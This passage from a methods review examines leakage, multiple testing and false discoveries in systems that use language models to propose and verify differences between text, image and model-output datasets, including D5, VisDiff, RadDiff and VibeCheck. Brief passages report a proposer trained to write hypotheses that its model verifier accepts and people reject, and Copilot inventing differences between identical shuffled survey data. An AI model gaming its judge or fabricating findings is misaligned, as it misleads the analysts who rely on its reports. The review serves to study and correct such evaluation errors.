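Verifier error probably explains some of the rest. Zhong and colleagues warn their crowdworkers about a halo effect, in which a rater accepts a property because the text has a related one. For example, "Really love the flight!!" does not mention a good breakfast, even though happy passengers are more likely to praise the breakfast. A verifier that makes this mistake will overstate differences between happy and unhappy passengers. The rows fit this explanation only loosely. "Vivid imagery" is a vague property and lost four-fifths of its score, while coronavirus is easy to recognise and lost less than a quarter. But lack of legroom is just as concrete, and its score fell from 0.38 to 0.16.

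One missing experiment is to run Flan-T5 on the validation texts that the crowdworkers rated, which would separate the two causes without requiring more crowdworkers. If Flan-T5's average score stayed near 0.29, the change of raters would explain the fall, and if it dropped to about 0.12, overfitting would. Zhong and colleagues released all the discoveries with their scores, along with both halves of the problems whose licences allow it, so anyone could also use Flan-T5 to rescore the discoveries for those problems on texts the system has not seen. That would show which untested discoveries fit the exploration half only by chance, but not which ones Flan-T5 scores wrongly.

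### Hypotheses that name their group

Even a perfect split would not stop some kinds of leakage. One comes from the research goal in the proposer's prompt, which usually describes how the two corpora differ. Including the goal makes the hypotheses more useful. Three of the authors rated 400 hypotheses for relevance from 0 to 2, without knowing which prompts had included the goal, and the average was 1.68 with it and 1.20 without. But the goal also contains the names of the groups, which can end up in the hypotheses.

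Zhong and colleagues found this when they compared reviews of American Airlines and Delta. The proposer wrote "mentions American Airlines' staff being unfriendly and unhelpful", which, taken literally, can hardly be true of a Delta review. Suppose 20% of each airline's reviews complain about the staff, and half of those complaints name the airline. A verifier that accepts only complaints naming American Airlines will find the property in 10% of American's reviews and none of Delta's. The score is then 0.10, and would be the same on new reviews, even though passengers complain about both airlines' staff equally often.

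The hypothesis should read "mentions staff being unfriendly and unhelpful". Zhong and colleagues already use GPT-3 to remove comparisons and mentions of "Group A" or "Group B", so that "contain longer sentences than those from group B" becomes "contain long sentences". This step does not catch real names such as "American Airlines", and Zhong and colleagues propose that future systems explicitly rewrite hypotheses that contain them. An analyst could also replace both airlines' names with the same placeholder in every review and hypothesis before scoring, and check whether the difference remains.

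The text can also reveal which group it came from. Crowdworkers who read descriptions of happy moments do not see the writer's gender, but they can often guess it. Zhong and colleagues worry that some might associate women's activities with family, and so rate a woman's text higher for "mentions children or family" than an equivalent text by a man. The same bias would affect ratings on the held-out half.

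### Example hypotheses and training data

The prompt's example hypotheses are another possible leak. They show the proposer what kind of answer the analyst wants, but the proposer may copy them. If the person who wrote the examples had read the whole corpus, the examples could carry information from the validation half into the prompt. If the writer had read neither half, a copied example could still pass a fair test on new texts, but the system would get credit for an idea it was given. Zhong and colleagues checked that the discoveries they reported were clearly different from the examples. In SynD5, they allowed up to two examples per problem and made sure none contained the answer.

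The verifier's training data could leak as well. To fine-tune Flan-T5, Zhong and colleagues collected crowdworker ratings for 3,138 pairs of a hypothesis and a text, taking the texts from the exploration halves. According to their code notes, fine-tuning raised the rank correlation between the model's scores and human ratings from 0.664 to 0.765. But a verifier trained on ratings from a problem would probably look more accurate on that problem than on a new one, because its training data include human ratings of some of the same hypotheses. To avoid this, they divided the pairs into three folds, keeping all the pairs from one problem together. For each problem, they used a verifier trained only on the two folds that did not contain it.

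Splitting by problem is the right kind of split, although a problem may be too small a unit. At 17,000 texts each, 675 problems would need about 11.5 million texts, but OpenD5 has only 4.4 million, so the average text probably appears in two or three problems. Headlines from ABC News, for instance, appear in several problems that compare different pairs of years. Two such problems can fall into different folds, so the verifier may have trained on the same headlines and on very similar hypotheses. Keeping all problems from one source in the same fold would prevent this.

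OpenD5 divides some long documents, including speeches by Federal Reserve governors, into paragraphs. Zhong and colleagues say that each half contains 50% of each corpus, but they don't specify whether they kept all the paragraphs of a speech in the same half. If they did not, one unusual speech could suggest a hypothesis in the exploration half and then confirm it in the validation half.

### Training the proposer on the verifier's scores

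Zhong and colleagues also tried to train a better proposer without human help. Because they could not fine-tune GPT-3, they used Flan-T5 and gave it the much easier task of describing how one group of four texts differs from another. They created 30,000 of these problems. For each, Flan-T5 wrote eight hypotheses and scored them on the same texts, and Zhong and colleagues trained it to produce the highest-scoring one. The training therefore used no held-out texts to select the best of eight hypotheses, and the same model served as proposer and verifier.

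The evaluation used new problems from 28 corpora that had been kept out of the training. Flan-T5's average score for the proposer's hypotheses rose from 0.22 to 0.37, while crowdworkers' scores rose only from 0.07 to 0.10 (p = 0.02). The proposer had improved, but by much less than one would conclude from Flan-T5's scores.

Even before this training, the model's score was about three times the human one. Flan-T5 scored 1,500 problems and people scored 200 from the same held-out corpora, so different data cannot easily explain the gap. This suggests that the raters, more than the texts, caused the fall in the table of 13. The two results are not fully comparable, because Flan-T5 had not been fine-tuned on human ratings in this test.

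The human scale probably explains part of the difference in improvement too. If people's scores had risen in the same proportion as the model's, they would have gone from 0.07 to about 0.12. They reached 0.10, which suggests that the proposer also learned to write some hypotheses that Flan-T5 accepts and people do not. The size of this effect is uncertain because the figures are small and rounded. Testing on unseen corpora could not reveal the effect as long as Flan-T5 was the judge, because Flan-T5 made the same mistakes there.

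## VisDiff and RadDiff: scoring descriptions on all the images

VisDiff, introduced by Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023) in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, applies D5's method to images. It takes two sets of images, such as people practising yoga in the mountains and people meditating there, and returns a ranked list of short descriptions that fit the first set better than the second. Unlike D5, which reserves half of each corpus for human raters, VisDiff scores every description on all the images.

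### From captions to a ranked list

VisDiff draws 20 images at random from each set, and BLIP-2, a model that describes pictures, writes a caption for each image. GPT-4 then reads the 40 captions and lists ten concepts that are more likely to be true of set A than of set B. VisDiff runs three rounds, each with a new random draw, to get 30 hypotheses.

The verifier is CLIP, a model that turns both images and texts into vectors (lists of numbers) that point in similar directions when the text fits the image. If e_x is the vector of image x and e_y the vector of hypothesis y, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

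$$v(x,y) = \frac{e_x \cdot e_y}{\lVert e_x\rVert\,\lVert e_y\rVert}$$

This measures degree of fit rather than giving "yes" answers that can be counted, so VisDiff ranks hypotheses by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the D5 results. It calculates AUROC on every image in both sets, including the 40 whose captions were used to generate the hypothesis.

VisDiff also uses a t-test to compare the two sets' average CLIP scores, and drops hypotheses that are not significant at 0.05. Dunlap and colleagues describe no correction for running 30 tests. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to about 0.0017. Without a correction, 30 false hypotheses scored on fresh images would produce 1.5 significant results on average. If the test is two-sided, half of those would point towards B, leaving 0.75 false descriptions of A per comparison.

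Fresh images would add little computing cost, because CLIP has to process each image only once, however many hypotheses there are.

### What the overlap adds

Most of the benchmark sets contain 100 images, so the 20 in a prompt are 20% of the images on which VisDiff scores the resulting hypotheses. Over three independent rounds, the proposer reads captions of about 49% of the images (1 − 0.8³). The 20% figure matters more than the 49%, because a hypothesis can only reflect chance patterns in the prompt that produced it.

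Suppose all 30 hypotheses are false, and each comes from a chance gap of two standard errors in its prompt, such as 9 of 20 images against 3 of 20. If f is the fraction of scored images that were in the prompt, and z is a gap measured in standard errors, then

$$z_{\text{all}} = \sqrt{f}\; z_{\text{seen}} + \sqrt{1-f}\; z_{\text{unseen}}$$

With f = 0.2, the seen images contribute 0.89 standard errors. A two-sided test at 0.05 requires 1.96, and the unseen images contribute at least the remaining 1.07 by chance about 12% of the time. On fresh images, a false hypothesis would pass in A's favour 2.5% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for larger sets.

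| Images per set | In the hypothesis's own prompt | Seen in some round | Added to the difference score by a gap of 0.30 in the prompt | False hypotheses that pass, out of 30 (0.75 on fresh images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 49% | 0.06 | 3.5 |
| 500 | 4% | 12% | 0.012 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0006 | 0.9 |

The last column is probably too high, because GPT-4 reads captions while CLIP scores the images, so a chance difference in the captions only partly carries over to the CLIP scores. Still, overlap affects significance more than it affects the size of a difference. With 500 images per side, overlap adds almost nothing to the score but could more than double the number of false hypotheses that pass. A minimum AUROC would easily remove these, because a hypothesis that barely passes has an AUROC of about 0.54. With 100 images per side, a hypothesis that barely passes has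 an AUROC of about 0.58, which is harder to distinguish from a modest real difference.

Some of VisDiff's applications use much smaller sets. Dunlap and colleagues compared CLIP, which can also classify images, with an older classifier, ResNet-50. For each of five classes, set A held the images that only CLIP classified correctly, and set B held the rest. The accuracies they report are all multiples of 0.02, which fits the 50 images per class in ImageNet's validation set. For pot pies, CLIP was right on 98% and ResNet on 66%. If there were 50 images, CLIP got 49 right and ResNet 33, so set A had only 16 or 17 images. That is fewer than a single prompt takes, so the proposer could have read captions of the entire set. The top description for this class was "Comparison of food size to coins", and one or two odd photographs might be enough to produce it.

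That description may be accurate for those 50 images. If an analyst only wants to know how two fixed collections differ, scoring all the images is the right procedure and overlap does no harm. But the researchers present these results as evidence of what CLIP is good at, which is a claim about other images too.

Fresh images would not fix another problem with this comparison. The verifier is a larger CLIP model, and the groups depend on which images CLIP recognised. CLIP misclassified 11 of the 50 images in the missile class, and those 11 made up at least a third of set B. Any description containing the word "missile" may therefore fit set A better according to CLIP, and the top description was "People posing with large missiles".

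For larger sets, VisDiff could remove the overlap without reserving any images by scoring each hypothesis only on images that were not in the prompt that produced it. Each prompt's images are drawn at random and the rounds are independent, so with 100 images per side, the 80 left out of a prompt are a fair sample. This would not correct for choosing the best of 30 hypotheses or for running many comparisons. VisDiff also compares ImageNet with ImageNetV2, a later imitation of it, separately for each of 1,000 classes. With 30 hypotheses per class, about 750 false ones would pass the t-test even on fresh images, and the published examples are among the highest-scoring hypotheses.

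### Results on known differences

To test VisDiff, Dunlap and colleagues built VisDiffBench, which has 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. For 150 of them, GPT-4 wrote pairs of phrases, such as "Men wearing Rolex watches" and "Men wearing Omega watches", and the researchers collected the top 100 Bing results for each phrase. The other 37 pairs compare ordinary ImageNet photographs with versions in another style or setting, such as sketches or scenes at dusk. GPT-4 gives a description 1 if it fully matches the known difference, 0.5 if it partly matches and 0 if it doesn't match. Accuracy is the best score among the top one or top five descriptions, averaged over the pairs.

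| Pairs | Images per set | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 100 | 88% | 99% |
| 50 medium | 100 | 75% | 86% |
| 50 hard | 100 | 61% | 80% |
| 37 style or setting | 500 | 78% | 96% |

The ranking contributes to these results, since without CLIP the hard pairs score only 54% for the top description and 68% for the top five. Overlap is unlikely to explain the success, because the phrases existed before anyone collected the images and the differences are large. By contrast, the best of 30 worthless hypotheses would have an AUROC of about 0.58 on 100 fresh images per side, or about 0.61 with the overlap assumed above.

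### Swapping images between the sets

Real datasets rarely differ so cleanly, so Dunlap and colleagues also mixed the sets by swapping images between them. At 100% purity they swapped no images, and at 0% they swapped half of each set. If a property holds for every image in the original A and none in the original B, then at purity p it holds for (1 + p)/2 of the new A and (1 − p)/2 of the new B. Its difference score is therefore p. At 40% purity, for example, 70% of the images in A and 30% of those in B have the property, so the score is 0.4.

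On the 50 hard pairs, top-1 accuracy fell from 63% at full purity to 49% at 40% purity, a small loss for so much mixing. At 0% purity it was close to zero. The VisDiff paper describes this as the expected result, because the two sets then have the same distribution and VisDiff "filters out invalid differences".

Accuracy cannot show whether VisDiff reports nothing when there is no difference to find, because it only counts matches with the original answer. Suppose the yoga and meditation photographs have been fully mixed, and VisDiff outputs "people beside a lake", "colourful mats" and "large groups", all of which passed the t-test by chance. None of them matches "people practising yoga", so the accuracy is zero, as it would be if VisDiff had output nothing.

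The original difference is also the least likely to appear by accident. If 50 of the 100 images in each set change places, both new sets contain exactly 50 yoga photographs, but the swap does not ensure equal numbers of photographs with lakes or mats.

In one later experiment, a match at 0% purity did expose false discoveries. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues, 2026) compares two systems. The first uses newer models than VisDiff but keeps its three rounds of 20 images and ten hypotheses, and its scoring on the complete sets. In the second, simpler system, one model looks at 100 images from each set and both proposes and ranks the differences. At 0% purity, the simpler system named the original difference in 35% of cases. Truetsch and colleagues suggest that the model recognised the two kinds of image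 as clusters within the mixed sets, and they point out that such an answer would be a false positive in any real use. The first system, which has a separate ranker, named the original difference in about 0% of cases, so scoring on the complete sets does remove this particular error. The simpler system's rate of false discoveries is at least 35%, because the count leaves out any other false differences it named.

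### Testing on random halves of one dataset

To measure false discoveries, an analyst could divide 200 images from one source at random into two sets of 100, run the whole system and count the hypotheses that pass the t-test. Every hypothesis that passes is a false discovery, because both sets come from the same source. The analyst would repeat this with many random splits and on several datasets. If the average count was well above the 0.75 expected for 30 hypotheses on fresh images, overlap would be the likely cause, and the analyst could check this by scoring the same hypotheses only on images outside their prompts. This procedure would not reveal a biased verifier, because CLIP would make the same errors on both sets.

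The runs at 0% purity are already close to this test. Counting the descriptions that survived would complete it, but neither Dunlap and colleagues nor Truetsch and colleagues report that count.

Researchers have run similar checks on other systems. *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* (2018) compares a machine-learning method with itself, changing only the random numbers, and shows that two ways of evaluating such methods wrongly report a difference. *DiffSpot* (2026), a benchmark for spotting changes between two images of a web page, includes 500 pairs with no difference to count false reports, whereas VisDiffBench has no such pairs.

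*LLMs are great at giving the expected shape of an answer* (2026) describes a simple version that the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski tried on Microsoft's Copilot. He simulated 2,000 free-text survey responses, labelled them "US", labelled an identical copy "UK", and shuffled the two together. Copilot described in detail how the countries differed. A proposer may therefore invent differences, especially when it knows the group names. The test would be easy for a complete system, though, because a verifier that gave the same answer to the same text would find a difference of exactly zero for every hypothesis, whereas random halves differ slightly by chance.

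The most direct measurements come from a related task, finding patterns in how a single model behaves. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several methods that rely on a language model's judgement and found false discovery rates between 0.4 and 0.95. They then used half of each method's query budget for discovery and the other half for testing on new queries, with a correction for multiple tests. This lowered the rates to around their target of 0.1, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average. These figures can't be transferred to VisDiff, which has a ranker and a t-test, but they are a good reason to measure its false discovery rate.

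### RadDiff feeds the scores back to the proposer

Later image systems have kept VisDiff's design. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) also merges three rounds into 30 differences for the ranker. *RadDiff*, which Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built to compare sets of chest X-rays, makes the largest changes, but it still draws 20 images per set and scores each hypothesis on all the images in both sets. The researchers do not describe a significance test.

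RadDiff replaces the general models with medical ones for captioning and ranking, and gives the proposer the X-rays as well as their captions. It also works in rounds, adding the five or ten best differences from one round to the next prompt for the proposer to refine. In a step called visual search, the proposer marks the part of the X-ray that shows each difference, and the next prompt includes enlarged crops of those areas.

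Shen and colleagues tested RadDiff on 57 pairs of X-ray sets whose differences radiologists had approved. VisDiff's top description was right for one pair (2%), while RadDiff reached 47%. Most of the gain came from the medical models. Refinement raised accuracy from 33% to 44% with the five best differences and to 46% with the ten best, and the full system with visual search reached 47%. That final figure is probably a little high, because the researchers chose the number of rounds by accuracy on the same 57 pairs, but this cannot explain much of the gap between RadDiff and VisDiff.

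Refinement creates a new route for leakage. After the first round, the proposer's prompt includes the best differences so far and their scores, which come from all the X-rays. If "small right pneumothorax" scores well by accident, the next round can produce several variations on it, and they will score well for the same reason. The direct overlap between prompt images and scoring images is small. The 20 images are about 3% of a set if each set has 614 X-rays, or 7% if each pair does (the paper's text and table disagree). Leaving the prompt images out of the scoring would work for VisDiff, but it does not prevent leakage through the scores.

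Refinement also clearly helps find real differences, so it is worth keeping. The analyst can calculate the scores used in the prompts on a proposal set, then score the final list on X-rays that no round has used. All of a patient's X-rays should go in the same set, since patients often have several.

The visual search prompt includes instructions to "Eliminate false positives" and to look for findings that are statistically more common in group A, but crops from 40 X-rays give the model little basis for doing either.

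Shen and colleagues applied RadDiff to questions without a known answer, such as how pneumonia patients who died in hospital differ from those who survived. They matched the groups by age and sex, and found more tubes and catheters and more extensive lung disease among those who died. Radiologists confirmed that the findings on these questions were meaningful and clinically consistent, and several agree with earlier studies. This is good evidence that the findings are plausible, but they could still be accidents of the sample. When comparing older and younger COVID-19 patients, the researchers also swapped sets A and B and got consistent results. Both runs used the same X-rays, so a chance difference would appear in both, with the direction reversed.

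The full lists in the appendix contain some contradictions. In a comparison of patients who died within 90 days with those who died in hospital, RadDiff lists both "Widespread bilateral parenchymal opacities more frequent" and "Absence of widespread pulmonary opacities and consolidations in some cases" for the same group. A property and its absence cannot both be more common in one group, so at least one description is wrong. The list has no scores or p-values to help a reader decide which.

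## Comparing two models that answered the same prompts

Researchers also use a proposer and a verifier to compare two AI models, such as an old version and its update. They usually give both models the same prompts, so that differences in the answers can't come from differences in the prompts. But answers to the same prompt resemble each other, and a random split of the answers puts some of them in the proposal set and the rest in the verification set.

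### Two claims that need different splits

Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, which describes AI agents that search for differences between models, gives an example of a habit tied to one kind of prompt. When asked for a short story about a "brave" member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash often named the hero Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the names.

Suppose an analyst compares two models on 20 prompts and collects 50 answers from each model to each prompt. When asked for a story about a brave firefighter, model A names a character Elias Thorne in 40 of its 50 answers, and model B never uses the name. If the analyst splits the answers at random, the verification set has about 500 answers from each model, and about 20 of A's contain the name. The proposer writes "names a character Elias Thorne", and the verifier measures a difference of 0.04, with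 a p-value below one in a million.

If the analyst splits by prompt instead, the firefighter prompt and all its answers go into the same set. If that is the proposal set, the hypothesis fails verification because the name appears in none of the remaining answers. If it is the verification set, the proposer's input never includes the name.

Splitting the answers at random and splitting them by prompt are both correct, but they support different claims. A random split supports the claim that the models differ *on this prompt set*. For that claim, the prompts are fixed and only the answers vary by chance, so the test should use new answers to the same prompts. This would suit a company that sends the same 20 prompts every day. Testing whether the models differ *in general* requires prompts the proposer has not seen, so all the answers to a prompt must go on the same side of the split. The prompts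 must also be a fair sample of those the claim is about.

A third option is to include the kind of prompt in the hypothesis, as in "when asked for a story about a brave person, A names the hero Elias Thorne". The analyst can then test the hypothesis on new prompts of that kind, as Madras and colleagues do when they draw new queries for each proposed behaviour.

### A thousand pairs of answers with the information of 182

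Several answers per prompt also make a result look more certain than it is. Suppose there are k prompts and each model answers every prompt m times, which gives km pairs of answers. For each pair, the analyst subtracts the verifier's judgement of B's answer from its judgement of A's. Let σ² be the variance of these differences, and let ρ be the correlation between two differences from the same prompt. A share ρ of the variance then comes from the prompts and the rest from chance variation between answers, so the average difference has variance

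$$\frac{\rho\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{km} = \frac{\sigma^2}{km}\left[1 + (m-1)\rho\right]$$

If all the pairs were independent, the variance would be σ²/km. The data therefore carry as much information as this many independent pairs:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 100 prompts, 10 answers from each model per prompt, and a correlation of 0.5, this is 1,000/5.5, or about 182. The table shows the result for other values, always with 100 prompts.

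| Answers per model to each prompt | Pairs in total | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 526 | 182 | 110 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 917 | 198 | 111 |

The correlation between answers to the same prompt is low for a difference that appears on every topic, such as shorter answers, and high for one that depends on the topic. At a correlation of 0.5, extra answers to the original 100 prompts cannot raise the effective sample size above 200, but adding 100 prompts with ten answers each would double it from 182 to 364.

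An analyst who treats the 1,000 pairs as independent underestimates the standard error by a factor of √5.5, or about 2.3. A two-sided test at the 5% level would then come out significant about 40% of the time when the models do not differ on average across prompts.

Splitting by prompt stops the leak but doesn't fix this error, because the verification set can still contain many answers to few prompts. The analyst should also *test* by prompt, averaging the differences within each prompt and running the test on those averages. With 100 verification prompts, the test uses 100 numbers and doesn't require an estimate of ρ. If the claim is only about these 100 prompts, variation between prompts is not a source of error, and all 1,000 pairs count as separate observations.

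### Stable Diffusion 1 and 2

Dunlap and colleagues used different prompts for proposing and scoring differences when they compared two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1 and Stable Diffusion 2, with VisDiff. They generated 1,634 images from PartiPrompts prompts and 10,000 from DiffusionDB prompts, apparently with each model. VisDiff proposed differences using only the PartiPrompts images. For this comparison, they gave the proposer both models' images for the same prompts, along with the prompts. They then scored the top five descriptions on the DiffusionDB images.

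| More true of Stable Diffusion 2 | AUROC, PartiPrompts | AUROC, DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful and dynamic collages of shapes or items | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Vibrant colours | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Strong contrast in colours | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Surfaces that reflect light | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Framed art, or art on a stand | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The scores barely changed on the second collection, which is evidence that the differences don't depend on the kind of prompt in PartiPrompts. A random split of one collection would have been a weaker test, because both halves would have contained the same kinds of prompt. Chance was already an unlikely explanation for the scores, since with 1,634 images per model the best of 30 worthless descriptions would score only about 0.52.

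CLIP produced all these scores, so Dunlap and colleagues also measured colour directly. On PartiPrompts, the average saturation (intensity of colour) was 112.61 for Stable Diffusion 2 and 110.45 for Stable Diffusion 1. On the unseen DiffusionDB prompts, it was 97.96 and 93.49. The gap grew from about 2% to about 5%, though the paper gives no standard errors. Saturation depended more on the prompts than on the model, and both models' images were much less saturated on DiffusionDB. If each model had been given a different set of prompts, Stable Diffusion 1 could have appeared to produce the more saturated images.

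More surprisingly, Stable Diffusion 2 often draws a white border or frame around the picture, which the paper calls a previously unknown characteristic. To check this without CLIP, Dunlap and colleagues ran an edge detector on images 512 pixels wide, looking for straight white lines 5 to 20 pixels thick and more than 300 pixels long. They found them in 13.6% of Stable Diffusion 2's DiffusionDB images and 5.4% of Stable Diffusion 1's. If they checked all 10,000 images from each model, the standard error of this 8.2-point gap is about 0.4 percentage points.

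However, the researchers also gave both models a *negative prompt*, a list of things to avoid, which included "cropped" and "out of frame". Stable Diffusion 2 may produce more borders partly because those words affect it differently. The DiffusionDB images can't rule this out if they were generated with the same negative prompt, as the paper's description suggests. Generating some images without the negative prompt would show whether it contributes to the difference.

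### Templates and near-duplicates

A split by prompt can also fail when some prompts share wording. "Write a story about a brave firefighter" and "Write a story about a brave sailor" are different prompts, so one can land in the proposal set and the other in the verification set. The Elias Thorne hypothesis would then pass verification again. To prevent this, the analyst can group prompts that share a template or have nearly the same meaning, and assign each group entirely to one set.

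The formula for the effective sample size also applies to groups of prompts. If 1,000 prompts come from 10 templates, each model answers each prompt once, and the correlation within a template is only 0.2, the prompts carry as much information as about 48 independent ones.

Pope and colleagues measure how much this matters. They compare a language model before and after a change, such as an edit to some of the facts it has stored. They keep all responses to a prompt on the same side of the split. They also sort the prompts into "contexts" (ready-made categories or clusters of prompts with similar meanings) and generate one hypothesis per context. The verifier first scores each hypothesis on held-out prompts from the same context, which may include near-duplicates of those the proposer saw. For hypotheses that pass, a second AUC is computed on prompts from other contexts.

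The second AUC was lower in every comparison. For a model with ten edited facts, tested on sentences to complete, the average fell from 0.709 to 0.608, losing about half of its margin above chance (0.5). For a model trained on another model's reasoning, tested on statements about personality and values, it fell only from 0.740 to 0.686. Some of the fall is probably selection bias, because the same scores determined both the first AUC and which hypotheses passed. The rest suggests that many of the differences are real but stronger on the kind of prompt used to find them.

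Even prompts from other contexts can share a template. All the personality prompts contain the question "Is the following statement something you would say?" One theme in the results is that the edited model tends to respond as if it were filling in an assessment, using diagnostic labels and rating scales. Pope and colleagues suggest that the format of the edits caused this, but the questionnaire-like template may also have encouraged it. Scoring the hypotheses generated from the personality prompts on the sentence-completion prompts would help separate the two explanations.

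Their experiments with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, also raise the problem of repeated answers. They generated 20 to 100 responses per question to get enough text. They split the data by question, but their statistical test treats every judgement as independent, and they describe no adjustment for repeated questions.

The effect is probably largest for a model trained to forget Harry Potter, where the verifier made 400 judgements per hypothesis, 200 for each model. The 817 TruthfulQA questions form 15 clusters of about 54 each. If half of each cluster went to verification and the correlation was 0.5, the 200 judgements per model would carry as much information as about 48 independent ones. The hypotheses that passed had an average AUC of 0.578, which is 2.7 standard errors above chance if all the judgements are independent, but only about 1.3 after this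 correction. This result matters little because fewer than one TruthfulQA hypothesis per run passed for this model. For the other two models, the average AUC was about 0.70, which would still be roughly three standard errors above chance after the correction.

### VibeCheck: learning from the prompts it got wrong

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to pairs of answers. Each data point is a prompt with both models' answers, so a split never separates two answers to the same prompt. Each hypothesis, called a "vibe", is a scale such as "formal to friendly". Two other language models, the verifiers, judge which answer is further along the scale, giving 1 if it is model A's, −1 if it is model B's and 0 for a tie. Each verifier judges every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped. The average over all prompts is the *separability score*, which corresponds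 to the difference score.

VibeCheck's main test compares Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. There are 839 training prompts and 839 test prompts. In each round, GPT-4o reads 20 prompts with both answers, five at a time, and proposes vibes. VibeCheck drops any vibe that the two judges rarely agree on or that has a separability score below 0.05. It then trains a simple classifier to identify Llama's answer from the scores on the remaining vibes. In the next round, GPT-4o reads prompts that the classifier got wrong and looks for differences the existing vibes miss.

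The researchers report how often the classifier identifies the right model on held-out prompts:

| Vibes used | Model-matching accuracy |
|---|---|
| VibeCheck, one round | 68.7% |
| VibeCheck, three rounds | 80.3% |
| Predefined list of ten | 72.1% |

GPT-4o wrote the predefined list without seeing any answers, so the list could not reflect chance patterns in the data. With 839 test prompts, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. One round of VibeCheck was therefore no better than the predefined list and may have been slightly worse, while three rounds were clearly better. The advantage came from the later rounds, so it matters which prompts GPT-4o read in those rounds.

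The paper is ambiguous about this. According to the appendix, the classifier makes predictions on "our entire set D", and the misclassified prompts come from D. D is most likely the training half, because the list of dataset sizes has only training and test prompts, with no validation set, and according to one caption the separability filter is applied to the training set. If so, the training half serves as both the proposal set and the verification set, and the test half is the final test set.

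On that reading, the separability scores used for filtering are not held-out results. The 20 prompts GPT-4o reads in a round are 2.4% of the training half and can raise a score by at most 0.024, about half of the 0.05 threshold. The classifier learned from all the training prompts, so it adds the same indirect leak as in the 2022 system by Zhong and colleagues. The prompts it got wrong are also unusual by construction, since Llama's answer looked like the other model's, and GPT-4o may produce a vibe that explains only a chance resemblance. Such a vibe would not help the classifier on new prompts, so the 80.3% would still be a fair result.

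If D also included the test half, the accuracy would be too high. The second and third rounds used 40 prompts. Even if all 40 came from the test half and the new vibes corrected the error on each one, accuracy would rise by only 4.8 points directly, while the reported rise was 11.7 points. Reading test prompts is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

The filter is also weak for smaller sets of prompts. Dunlap and colleagues ran VibeCheck separately on science and coding questions, with 346 training prompts. With that many prompts, a worthless vibe's score has a standard error of up to 0.054, so it can easily exceed 0.05 by chance.

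Held-out accuracy shows that the vibes together distinguish the models, but not that each vibe has the right name. In one example, the judge had to decide which answer about a parabola was more technically accurate, and it chose Llama's, which was wrong. If the judges often mistake a confident style for accuracy, a vibe called "technical accuracy" could help identify Llama on new prompts even though Llama is not more accurate.

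Accuracy also depends on the mix of prompts. After one round it was 74.1% on writing prompts but 65.2% on science and coding questions. The test prompts come from the same mix as the training prompts, so 80.3% is an estimate for Chatbot Arena, and accuracy could be quite different for, say, a customer-service tool.

### Held-out conversations and prompts written for the test

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* has the cleanest design of these comparisons. The researchers took 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and generated one response per prompt from each model. They produced hypotheses from these responses and used a judge model on the same responses to discard hypotheses that pointed in the wrong direction. They then scored the rest on 500 held-out prompts, which therefore served as a final test set. Because each model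 answered each prompt only once, there are no repeated answers to correct for. Some near-duplicates may remain, because real users often resend a prompt with small changes.

For each held-out prompt, the judge decides which response fits the hypothesis better, or that neither does, without knowing which model is predicted to fit it better. The researchers report how often the behaviour appears (frequency, f) and, when it appears, how often it is in the predicted model's response (accuracy, a). The equivalent of the difference score is f(2a − 1). For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gives harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of 3.4% (17 of 500 prompts), so the difference was only 0.034. The hypothesis that its answers are shorter had a difference of 0.73. Reporting only the difference would make the harmful advice look negligible, although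 it is the more important finding.

A report of "no difference" applies only to the kind of prompts tested, because held-out prompts from the same source can't reveal a behaviour that the source rarely triggers. Another model in the study had been trained to assume that the user is a woman. Neither of the methods tested found this, and the researchers later established that few WildChat prompts would trigger it.

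Google DeepMind lets an agent write its own prompts instead of using a fixed set. The agent can question both models for up to ten turns, and has instructions to assume that they are identical until it finds strong evidence otherwise. In one test, the researchers changed how a model indented Python code, but only when the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent reported that one model indents with four spaces and the other with two, but didn't mention the animal condition. A few requests for Python code that didn't mention animals would have shown that its description was too broad.

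Across these tests, the agent was generally better at identifying what had changed than at identifying which prompts triggered the change. One possible reason is that the same agent proposes a difference and chooses the prompts to test it, so it may choose prompts too similar to those that led to the proposal. Google DeepMind expects that using separate runs for proposing and validating would substantially reduce false positives. The validating run would need prompts both inside and outside the proposed condition to test whether the agent described that condition correctly.

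## Text from randomised trials: when a held-out test is valid

In a randomised trial, researchers assign a treatment at random, so a systematic difference between the groups afterwards is an effect of the treatment. If participants answer questions in their own words, a proposer can look for effects that nobody planned to measure. For example, a job-training programme might change how people write about their health.

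To estimate such an effect, the researchers need a rule that turns each text into a category or a number. Egami and colleagues call this rule the *codebook function*, or g. In the systems described so far, the hypotheses and the verifier together form this rule. Egami and colleagues argue that researchers should fix the rule on one part of the data and apply it to another, for two reasons. First, a rule written from a sample can overfit to chance features of that sample. Second, a rule written after reading the answers depends on who happened to receive the treatment.

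### A codebook that depends on who was treated

Egami and colleagues illustrate the second reason with an imaginary experiment on four people:

| | Topic if treated | Topic if not treated |
|---|---|---|
| Persons 1 and 2 | Candidate morals | Taxes |
| Persons 3 and 4 | Polarisation | Immigration |

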